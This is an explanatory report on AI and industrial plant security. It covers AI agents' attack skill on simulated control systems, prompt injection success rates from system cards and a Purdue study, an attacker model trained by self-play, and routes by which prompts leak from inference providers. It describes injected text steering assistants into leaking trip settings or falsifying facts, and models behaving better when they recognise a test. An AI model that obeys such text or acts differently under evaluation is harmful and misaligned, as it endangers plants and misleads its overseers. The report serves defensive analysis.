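Newer models have already replaced the ones Forescout used, and results in this field go out of date within months. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it when AISI first tested the model, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* that in tests, frontier models got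 into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes.

These tests mainly measure general skill. A controller on a workbench has no interlocks or operating limits to learn about, and a simulated plant has only those its designers gave it. Frenos, another security company, came closer to testing the use of site knowledge. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that its researchers gave ten AI models information about potential targets and asked them to plan attacks with specific objectives. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest US model with publicly available weights succeeded in 5.2%. The sample was large, with 2,520 attempts at complete plans, but Frenos has not named the models, so nobody else can check the comparison. The scores also do not show how well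 the models would have done without the target information.

If any intruder can ask an AI model how relays or refrigeration circuits work, a lack of engineering training will stop fewer of them. The hardest information to get may then be details of the site that no model has learned, such as which sensor triggers a particular automatic shutdown and at what reading. On this view, AI makes a stolen safety map more valuable because many more people could use it.

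AI could also help intruders who have no stolen map. Frenos' co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that once attackers are inside an industrial network, AI could help them map its systems quietly and find weaknesses, without the time pressure that people face. Something like a first step occurred at the water utility in Monterrey, one of nine Mexican government bodies that an unidentified attacker breached between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker was looking for data to steal. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as an important target, according to Help Net Security. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond it. In ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems*, Dragos concludes that AI has made operational technology (OT) more visible to intruders who are already in office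 networks.

An attacker who finds the gateway still has much to work out before understanding the trip logic behind it. AI has had difficulty rebuilding that logic even with every document, as Fu and Gabriel found with their plant's printout. Newer models would probably do better. Stolen drawings would then be more dangerous, and a finished map would give an attacker less of an advantage over them, though the map itself would be no safer.

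Testing the same models on the same simulated plant, with and without its safety map, would directly measure the map's value. Until someone publishes such a test, the incidents suggest a mixed answer. Intruders can disrupt a plant without its records, and AI will probably make that easier. But for precise physical damage, site knowledge seems to be becoming the scarcer ingredient. Some of that knowledge may already be leaking. Kaspersky's researchers think that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

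Real attackers have adopted these tools too. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA and other agencies issued an advisory about attacks on Siemens controllers at critical US sites. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attacks involved AI.

### Should safety depend on secrecy?

A security specialist might object that a plant that is safe only while nobody reads its drawings is not really safe, and that its owner should fix the weaknesses instead of hiding them. This objection applies a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if it fell into enemy hands, so that only the key needs protecting. Cryptographers still design ciphers this way.

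The objection is stronger for a plant than it may seem, because many people have seen the drawings. Contractors, equipment makers and former employees know parts of the safety map, and old copies may remain on forgotten servers. Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who could correct them. The plant's complexity used to provide some protection even when documents leaked. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* calls this "a thin layer of security by obscurity" and, citing Dragos, says that era is over.

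Kerckhoffs' principle works for ciphers because a key is small and quick to replace. If someone steals it, the owner makes another, and the stolen one cannot decrypt new messages. A plant cannot replace its trip settings so easily, and changing how its safeguards depend on each other may require new cables and valves. Even software can be slow to repair in a plant. Dragos found that 25% of the vulnerability advisories it examined in 2025 came with no patch or other mitigation. It judged that 71% of vulnerabilities could be handled with compensating controls or left until the next maintenance cycle. The UK NCSC adds that exposed details remain relevant for longer than in an office network because industrial equipment stays in service for so long.

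So secrecy can give a site time to make repairs, but it cannot replace them. Engineers could give secrecy no credit as a safeguard, just as HSE tells assessors to give none to the ordinary control system. They would assume that an intruder already has the safety map when they judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but would still protect the map.

The map can also help a site reduce the harm a leak would do. If engineers learn from an assistant's graph that the vessel's alarm and trip share a sensor, they can install a second one, which makes a stolen copy of the old graph less useful. But the work may have to wait months for a planned shutdown, and until then the site has a written record of a serious weakness it has not fixed. Lists of such unresolved findings, and the hazard studies and security tests that produce them, need tighter restrictions than the rest of the map.

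## Prompt injection and how often it succeeds

An outsider may be able to get information from a site's safety map through the plant assistant, which already has permission to read it, without breaking into the server that stores it. In a prompt injection attack, the outsider places text where the assistant's model will read it. That text could make the model reveal a trip setting to someone who should not have it.

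### Why models can mistake data for instructions

Older software usually keeps commands and data apart. When a maintenance program looks up a part number, it can send the database a fixed command and pass the part number separately. The database only compares the text in the part-number field with other part numbers, even if that text contains a command. A language model has no separate channel for data because it receives its whole context as one sequence of text.

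Developers label the pieces by origin and train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned. That tendency is strong in the newest models and weak in some others, but it is never a guarantee like the one the database gives.

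A plant assistant also can't disregard every instruction it finds in a document, because plant documents are full of them. The restart procedure for the pressure vessel is a list of commands, and an engineer who asks for it wants them in the right order. The model has to pass on instructions meant for people and ignore any meant for itself. It can tell them apart only by their wording and context, which an attacker can imitate.

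### Direct and indirect injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the operator's or developer's instructions. For example, a contractor with an account on the plant assistant might try to make it reveal shutdown logic that the operator has told it to show only to safety engineers. In an indirect attack, the model encounters hostile instructions in outside content while working for an honest user.

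*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits indirect injection to Willison (2022) and to Greshake and colleagues (2023). The paper distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which is meant to get dangerous or offensive content out of a model. An injection can be used to cause any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to protect the trip settings in a safety map, because they are not harmful content and safety engineers routinely ask for them.

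An assistant's exposure to indirect attack depends on what it reads. Fu and Gabriel's assistant works from control logic exported by the plant's own engineering software, so an outsider has few places to insert text. An assistant for maintenance staff may read supplier manuals, repair tickets that contractors fill in, email, and log entries that contain text from other programs. A manual can stay in the assistant's index for years, and a change to one passage would reach everyone whose question retrieves it.

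A direct attacker needs access to the assistant but can read its reply on the screen. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account but has to get the reply out of the site, which flaws in several products have made possible.

### What the developers have measured

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that a model resists, so a score of 99.79% means that 0.21% of the attacks succeeded.

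Many of OpenAI's test attacks come from GPT-Red, a language model trained to write prompt injections, which the company introduced in *GPT‑Red* (2026). It attacks directly, as a user, and indirectly, through material such as files, web pages, emails and tool output. OpenAI also worked with the security company Gray Swan, which tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 indirect attacks selected from its contests earlier in 2026. Those attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments.

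Anthropic breaks its results down by the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reported the figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) took a figure from that model's card. The figure covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses.

| Model | Source of the attacks | Where they arrived | Tries | Attack success rate |
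|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | User's messages | Average per try | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Outside content | Average per try | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated tests | User's messages | Average per try | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated tests | Outside content | Average per try | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Coding, computer use, tools | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
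| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Coding, computer use, tools | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's tests | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Anthropic's tests | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Anthropic's tests | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks, the tasks and the number of tries all differ. The 0.41% is also ambiguous. It could be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 tries succeeded, in which case it already accounts for a persistent attacker. If it is instead the share of individual tries that succeeded, a persistent attacker would succeed considerably more often.

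In OpenAI's own tests, its models are clearly worse at resisting indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out this gap in August, and it persists in GPT-6 Sol, another member of the GPT-6 family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. A site that picks a different model from the same family can therefore get quite different protection.

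The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra also depends on the attacker. The success rate fell by a factor of about 18 for OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, but only about three for Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, so I'd put more weight on the smaller improvement when judging how well they would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

According to press reports, prompt injection attacks had a success rate of 4.8% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra. Anthropic's models have done well on Gray Swan's tests before. In June, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

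Models have quickly become better at resisting known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and 42.3% of a stronger set aimed at search and function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of the connector attacks and 91.0% of the stronger set. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, resisted 94.6% of the stronger set, so the most capable model isn't always the most resistant. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

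GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96% of indirect attacks in one test, did much worse in another. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task with a simulated message board where existing posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents and revised it repeatedly to provoke failures, so the 52% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the instructions reached the model as text written by someone else, much as they would in a maintenance ticket.

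Both companies released newer models in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the older rates may not apply to them because resistance can fall between versions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in the GPT-6.2 models' jailbreak resistance and adjusted the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaking is a different attack from injection, but a site would be unwise to assume that an upgrade leaves resistance to either unchanged.

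### What repeated tries add

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of what persistence can achieve. When it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, one try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th try the figure was 78.6%. If each try had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeded independently with p = 0.178, eight tries would be enough to reach a 79% chance of at least one success, and the chance that all 200 failed would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. The 200 real tries were therefore no more successful than eight independent ones would have been.

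The likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over very different cases. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 21.4% of the test cases and succeed on 22.6% of tries in the rest. The average for a single try is still 17.8%, but repeated tries can never succeed in more than 78.6% of cases. Real cases probably range more gradually from easy to nearly impossible, and a 500th try might have succeeded in a few of the cases that had resisted until then. If an attacker's attempts are all variations on one idea, many of them would also fail together.

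When cases differ like this, the formula gives too high an answer if p stays fixed within each case. It can give too low an answer if the attacker learns from failures, because p then rises with each try.

Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 tries to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded. An assistant that offers a few fixed queries may resemble that environment more than it resembles a graphical desktop, but this is an untested guess.

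For an assistant that reads thousands of documents, n should be the number of times hostile text enters the model's context. This differs from the number of documents because most contain no attack, while a single one that does can account for many tries. If someone had altered the manual for the vessel's 12 bar alarm, the altered passage could enter the context whenever an operator asked about that alarm. Because the model's output is partly random, each question would be a new chance for the attack to work.

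The next table applies the formula to three of OpenAI's rates for indirect attacks, as if the tries were independent.

| Rate per try | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Anthropic's results suggest that the real figures would be lower on average, perhaps by a lot. A thousand readings of one altered passage do no harm if the model always resists it, but if the model is susceptible to it, the attack will probably succeed early and keep succeeding. A site can't tell from an average rate which kind of passage it has. A low rate per try still helps, because it gives the site longer to find and remove the passage.

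The published rates apply only when an attack is already present. The tests don't measure how often someone puts one in a supplier's manual, so they don't give the chance that a plant will suffer an injection in a given year.

### Six thousand emails and a trained attacker

In a public challenge, however, people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to get it to reveal a secret, and all of them failed. At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, 6,000 independent tries would produce about 13 successes. Either the senders' attacks were weaker than OpenAI's, or this assistant and its secret were one of the resistant cases. If the emails were a fair sample of a larger set of attacks, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate for that set below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

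The human attackers were probably not a fair sample of what a plant would face, because people seem to be much worse at prompt injection than a model trained for it. OpenAI rebuilt an earlier injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target and compared GPT-Red's results with those of the human attackers. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training.

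OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, by self-play, in which it learns at the same time as a varied group of defending models. The simulated settings specify what the attacker controls, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the user's task, so they can't win just by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs that follow a model's initial training.

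The finished attacker, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks fell to 0.05%. The company found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. The refusal result is important for a plant because an assistant that refuses to discuss trips would be useless there.

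This is good evidence that training works, and the 0.05% comes from settings that OpenAI kept out of the training. But the attacker was the same one the model had learned to resist. A new attacker with different methods might succeed more often, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

### Injection into industrial documents

Most of these tests concern office work, browsing and programming. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), a Purdue University study, covers work closer to that of an industrial plant. The researchers asked models to turn technical records into standard industrial documents in six tasks, including summarising a chemical's hazards from its safety data sheet, writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and preparing quality-control reports.

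The study used five synthetic source documents for each task and placed the hostile instruction either inside the document or at the end of the prompt. The instructions had five aims: to override the task, leave something out, falsify a fact, break the required format, or leak information. Software then searched the output for signs that the attack had worked.

Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 succeeded, or 65.1%. The model made the largest difference.

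| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The overall figure of 65.1% is a poor guide to current models because three of the five models tested are small open ones and GPT-4o is old. A different selection would have produced a very different average. The write-up is also careless in places. It calls the Claude model both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and the design it describes would give 4,500 attacks instead of 3,000.

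Success also depended on the attack's aim. Claude leaked information in only 2% of the relevant trials and never obeyed an override, but it accepted false information in 45%. GPT-4o accepted false information every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary work, because people often tell a model that a figure is out of date. The maintenance task was the worst affected, with 97% of falsifications succeeding across all the models. At a plant, an assistant that tells the night shift the wrong trip setting could do harm without leaking anything. The researchers recommend checking such facts against several sources.

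Instructions inside documents succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those at the end of the prompt 73.2%. OpenAI found that outside content is the more dangerous route, but it made a different comparison. Its direct attacks come from a user whose messages rank below the operator's instructions, and it trains its models on that ranking. Watson and colleagues added the attack to the prompt that contained the task. They suspect that its closeness to the model's answer also helped.

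In one trial, Claude recognised that a confidential reference number in a supplier's document looked out of place and recommended a review, but repeated the number in its warning. An assistant could similarly refuse an instruction correctly but copy a trip setting into its explanation. Such repetition also makes the automatic scoring less certain, since a model that quotes an attack to report it may look as if it obeyed.

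Given the results for small models, a site that chooses a local model to keep its records out of the cloud may be accepting weaker resistance to injection. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable are available only through their developers and the developers' cloud partners. Fu and Gabriel tested their assistant with a Qwen model that runs on site. Neither Astra's 0.21% nor the 89.7% failure rate of an older, smaller Qwen model applies to it, so a site would have to run its own tests to find out how much weaker its resistance is.

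### What a benchmark can't show about a determined attacker

An average success rate counts every attack equally, but an attacker can keep using the one that works best. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that this class succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeed against that model 0.05% of the time on average, so the rate for this class could be up to 200 times the average.

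Gray Swan's attacks were also written for contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers could not adapt them to it. A serious group would tailor its attacks to the particular model and assistant. OpenAI demonstrated the difference on a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order. An alarm that sounded after many failed attempts might have detected very little, because the failures had happened in the simulation.

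Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered highly aware. If a model is more suspicious of test documents than of real maintenance files, the test will overstate its resistance to prompt injection. The size of this error is hard to determine, because a convincing measurement would need a test that the model did not recognise.

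Finally, an attack success rate counts every successful injection equally, whether it reveals one alarm setting or the shutdown logic for a whole turbine. A state group looking for a way to damage a plant might need only one success of the second kind, and how much that success reveals depends on what the assistant can access at the time.

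## How information leaves an assistant

A successful prompt injection changes what a model writes, but the attacker still has to receive the output. Plant records can also get out without any injection, for instance when an intruder copies them from the company that runs the model. Information can leave by five main routes: an answer shown to the wrong person, an outbound request, the company that runs the model, an exposed store or access key, and recall from the model's weights. Moving the assistant onto a disconnected server closes some of these routes completely but barely affects others.

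### Answers shown to the wrong person

Suppose a contractor asks why the pressure vessel's alarm sounded, and the assistant's reply mentions the 14 bar trip setting, which the site shows only to its safety engineers. The software searched its records using the assistant's permissions, which cover all of them, instead of the contractor's, so the setting leaked without anyone attacking the assistant.

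The same thing can happen if the software checks the contractor's permissions correctly but the site set them too loosely years ago. A shared folder that anyone in the company can open may have stayed private in practice because few people knew what was in it. An assistant that searches every folder will bring up that folder's contents whenever they match a question.

Software faults and carelessness can also expose an assistant's answers to the wrong people. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In 2025, the company withdrew an option for sharing conversations after some shared conversations appeared in Google searches. An engineer at a plant could similarly expose an answer by pasting it into a supplier's repair ticket.

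A user who keeps asking questions may be able to extract much of the text an assistant can search. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT that had files to search. All 25 disclosed some of that material within two questions. With 100 questions, the researchers recovered verbatim 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words. They recovered more text from the collection, about 47,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the book.

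Newer models follow their operators' instructions more reliably, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a current one. But even a cautious model can leak information, as Claude did in Watson and colleagues' tests when it repeated a confidential number in a warning. Checking the user's permissions before retrieval is more dependable than telling the model not to reveal information, because the model can't repeat a record that never entered its context. A cap on the size of each answer, like the 150-node limit in Fu and Gabriel's assistant, slows this kind of collection but doesn't stop it.

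### Outbound requests

An attacker without an account needs a way to get the information out. An assistant that can send email, open web pages or call outside services could send it. The chat window could too, because it makes its own requests, such as fetching a picture, and a request can carry information. The attack requires three conditions, and preventing any one of them stops it: hostile text reaches the model, the assistant has access to something worth taking, and the software allows a request that the attacker can read.

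Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails, calendar and files, has had two well-documented flaws that could leak information, EchoLeak and the newer SearchLeak. Both combined prompt injection with older types of web flaw. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* covers SearchLeak and compares it with EchoLeak.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
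|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by | Aim Security, 2025 | Varonis Threat Labs, June 2026 |
| What the user had to do | Nothing | Click one link |
| Data within reach | Emails, chats and files that Copilot could draw on | Emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and indexed files that the user could open |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Fix | Microsoft, on its own servers | Microsoft, on its own servers |

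The link in SearchLeak led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that checks for suspicious websites would probably have let it through. The user didn't have to type anything or enter a password. The most useful things an attacker could have taken included login codes and password-reset links that were still valid.

CVSS is a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. A 6.5 counts as medium, but Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical under its own system. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the click, and found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US national vulnerability database, although some coverage gave 7.5. Under the scoring formula, the click lowers a score by only about one point, which is less than the gap between SearchLeak and EchoLeak, so the two scores must also reflect different judgements of the damage.

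A single click isn't much of an obstacle in a large organisation. If one recipient in twenty clicks on such a link, the chance that at least one of fifty will do so is 92%. The base score also doesn't reflect what a particular customer keeps in its files, so a flaw rated 6.5 has the same score whether a company's assistant can read canteen menus or trip settings.

Varonis demonstrated SearchLeak as a proof of concept. Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything, and said it had no evidence of malicious use. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, treats the flaw as exploited, but the entry is labelled as AI-generated and contains no evidence of an attack, so Microsoft's statement is more reliable.

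Before Varonis found SearchLeak, its researcher Dolev Taler reported a similar one-click flaw in the personal version of Copilot in August 2025, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. The business version had additional safeguards, but SearchLeak got past them. Patching one leak therefore doesn't rule out others, and Varonis advises companies to let Copilot index less material.

If the user is a safety engineer, such a flaw could expose most of the safety map. But a plant assistant rarely needs pictures or pages from the internet, so a site can block almost all outbound requests with little inconvenience to its users. Blocking them is harder for an office assistant that people use to read email and open links.

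### The company that runs the model

When a site uses a cloud model, every question sends the whole context, including any shutdown logic the software has retrieved, to another company. The company that runs a model on its own hardware is called an inference provider. Many customers reach providers through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that passes requests to a pool of providers. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that every company along the way can read the full prompt and reply. Information leaks if any of these companies suffers a breach, keeps text it should have deleted, or passes the text to someone else.

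Customers with sensitive material often ask for zero data retention (ZDR). Under this setting, a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026). A customer can't normally check whether a provider keeps this promise. ZDR also applies only after processing, so the provider still needs the readable text while the model works on it.

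#### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026, Dragos published a test of how well AI providers protect prompts. From July to November, its researchers sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique secrets, called canaries (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The canaries included web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Dragos could see whenever anyone used one.

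Each secret appeared in exactly one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from that prompt. Dragos had a record of the model, router and privacy setting for each request. That record alone doesn't identify who leaked the secret, because several companies may have handled the prompt. But if secrets sent to one provider are used whichever router carries them, while secrets sent through the same routers to other providers are not, the leak is probably at that provider or at a company it passes requests to.

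Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes by getting the systems along them to reveal themselves. Several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. For those routes, a customer has no complete list of the companies that can read a prompt.

The researchers found signs that attackers had stolen data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that one attacker appears to have breached two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both on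 a single rented server. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos is almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise to delete them afterwards could not have helped, although KBY Technologies cautions that nobody has confirmed the cause. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried zero-data-retention (ZDR) flags. Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, wrote that such flags don't help when the attacker is already inside.

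#### Leaks without a break-in

Some of the prompts leaked without a breach. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller wins each request, sellers switched on logging and collected what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and one of them typed in login attempts by hand. Dragos also found a router whose operator was sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator says this has stopped.

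The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". They also opened links in prompts sent to US companies hosting the lab's models. In one case, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concluded that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt.

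On 24 November, the Chinese lab MiniMax attributed similar behaviour to a security monitoring system. It said the system had extracted links from some requests, including zero data retention (ZDR) requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some. It has disabled this on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It also says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that anyone had disclosed prompts or responses to third parties.

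If MiniMax is the lab in Dragos's study, someone could also have copied the link in the chat from its logs without having the rest of the prompt. The lab would still have kept part of a request that the customer had marked for no retention. The difference between keeping links and keeping whole prompts matters to a plant, because a system that collects only links would take an internal web address but not a trip setting.

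An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than an attempted login, because security software often opens links automatically, while a login attempt with a stolen key is very hard to explain innocently. The evidence for the three breaches is therefore stronger than the evidence about what the Chinese lab intended.

#### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it included some endpoints as a precaution and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks and will require validation before restoring ZDR status.

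Neither company has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter links to security announcements from Novita, Phala and Together AI, and notes that some affected providers haven't made theirs public. Because Dragos withheld the names, outsiders can't check all of its findings. But a routing company doesn't normally drop suppliers because of a rumour, and providers have since acknowledged some of the problems.

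#### What the canaries can't detect

A canary key reveals a theft only if someone uses it. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of trying each stolen key, the chance of setting off an alarm is 87% with 200 stolen keys, but only about 5% with five. A thief who wants shutdown logic, not cloud accounts, might never try a key. Dragos's bait was attractive to people who steal credentials, so the study is less likely to have caught a state group collecting industrial records.

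The study therefore doesn't show that prompts stayed private at the providers where no canary was triggered. It also can't give a breach rate for the industry, because Dragos didn't test a random sample of providers and doesn't know how many thieves never used the secrets. It does show that prompts can leak for months without the provider noticing. Dragos recommends that companies put canaries in their own prompts and treat any use as a break-in. A plant could put a false login in its safety map, but an intruder who only wanted the trip settings could read them without triggering it.

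#### Other provider incidents

Two providers reported intrusions of their own in November. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one of these, the second at Fireworks AI, exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI. The people who typed those chats were using Notion, a note-taking and planning service, and may never have heard of Fireworks. A plant could be in the same position if it buys an assistant from a company that rents its model from another company.

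The other intruder got into NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them. These included requests in a confidential mode, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing. The company does not say that the intruder read any. Still, the incident shows how someone could read a prompt that the provider never stores.

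A company that relays messages between a user and an AI assistant can also change them. Dragos found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises a separate study of 428 routers, in which 17 used planted Amazon credentials and nine inserted harmful commands. Most of the routers were free, so the study is weak evidence about established providers. A router that can alter replies could still give a control room the wrong trip setting.

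ZDR still has some value. If a provider really deletes prompts, a later intruder can't take them. Dragos suggests dealing directly with a major provider to keep the number of companies involved as small as possible. A site that does so still has to trust that provider with the shutdown logic it sends.

### Exposed stores and access keys

An intruder who can open an assistant's document index, conversation logs or backups can get information without going through the assistant. These leak in the same ways as other databases and files, such as when someone leaves one open to the network or an access key ends up where outsiders can find it. An access key is a string of characters that software presents in place of a username and password, and it usually works for anyone who has it.

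Together AI leaked customers' prompts this way. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026, and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a key to that repository in public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples. They contained five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, which could mean Together is one of Dragos's three providers. The outsider also tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

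The provider created this risk with only a few days of test samples, and whoever made the test set probably didn't think of it as a store of customers' secrets. A plant that saves real questions to test a new version of its assistant would create a similar file, with the retrieved interlock records still attached.

Some software holds keys to many systems. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a LiteLLM gateway, a program that connects a company's applications to several models. The attacker took keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and database connection details. A plant assistant that keeps the keys to its model, document index and historian on one machine would be exposed in the same way, even if each of those systems were secure.

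An employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI accidentally published an access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key worked for at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

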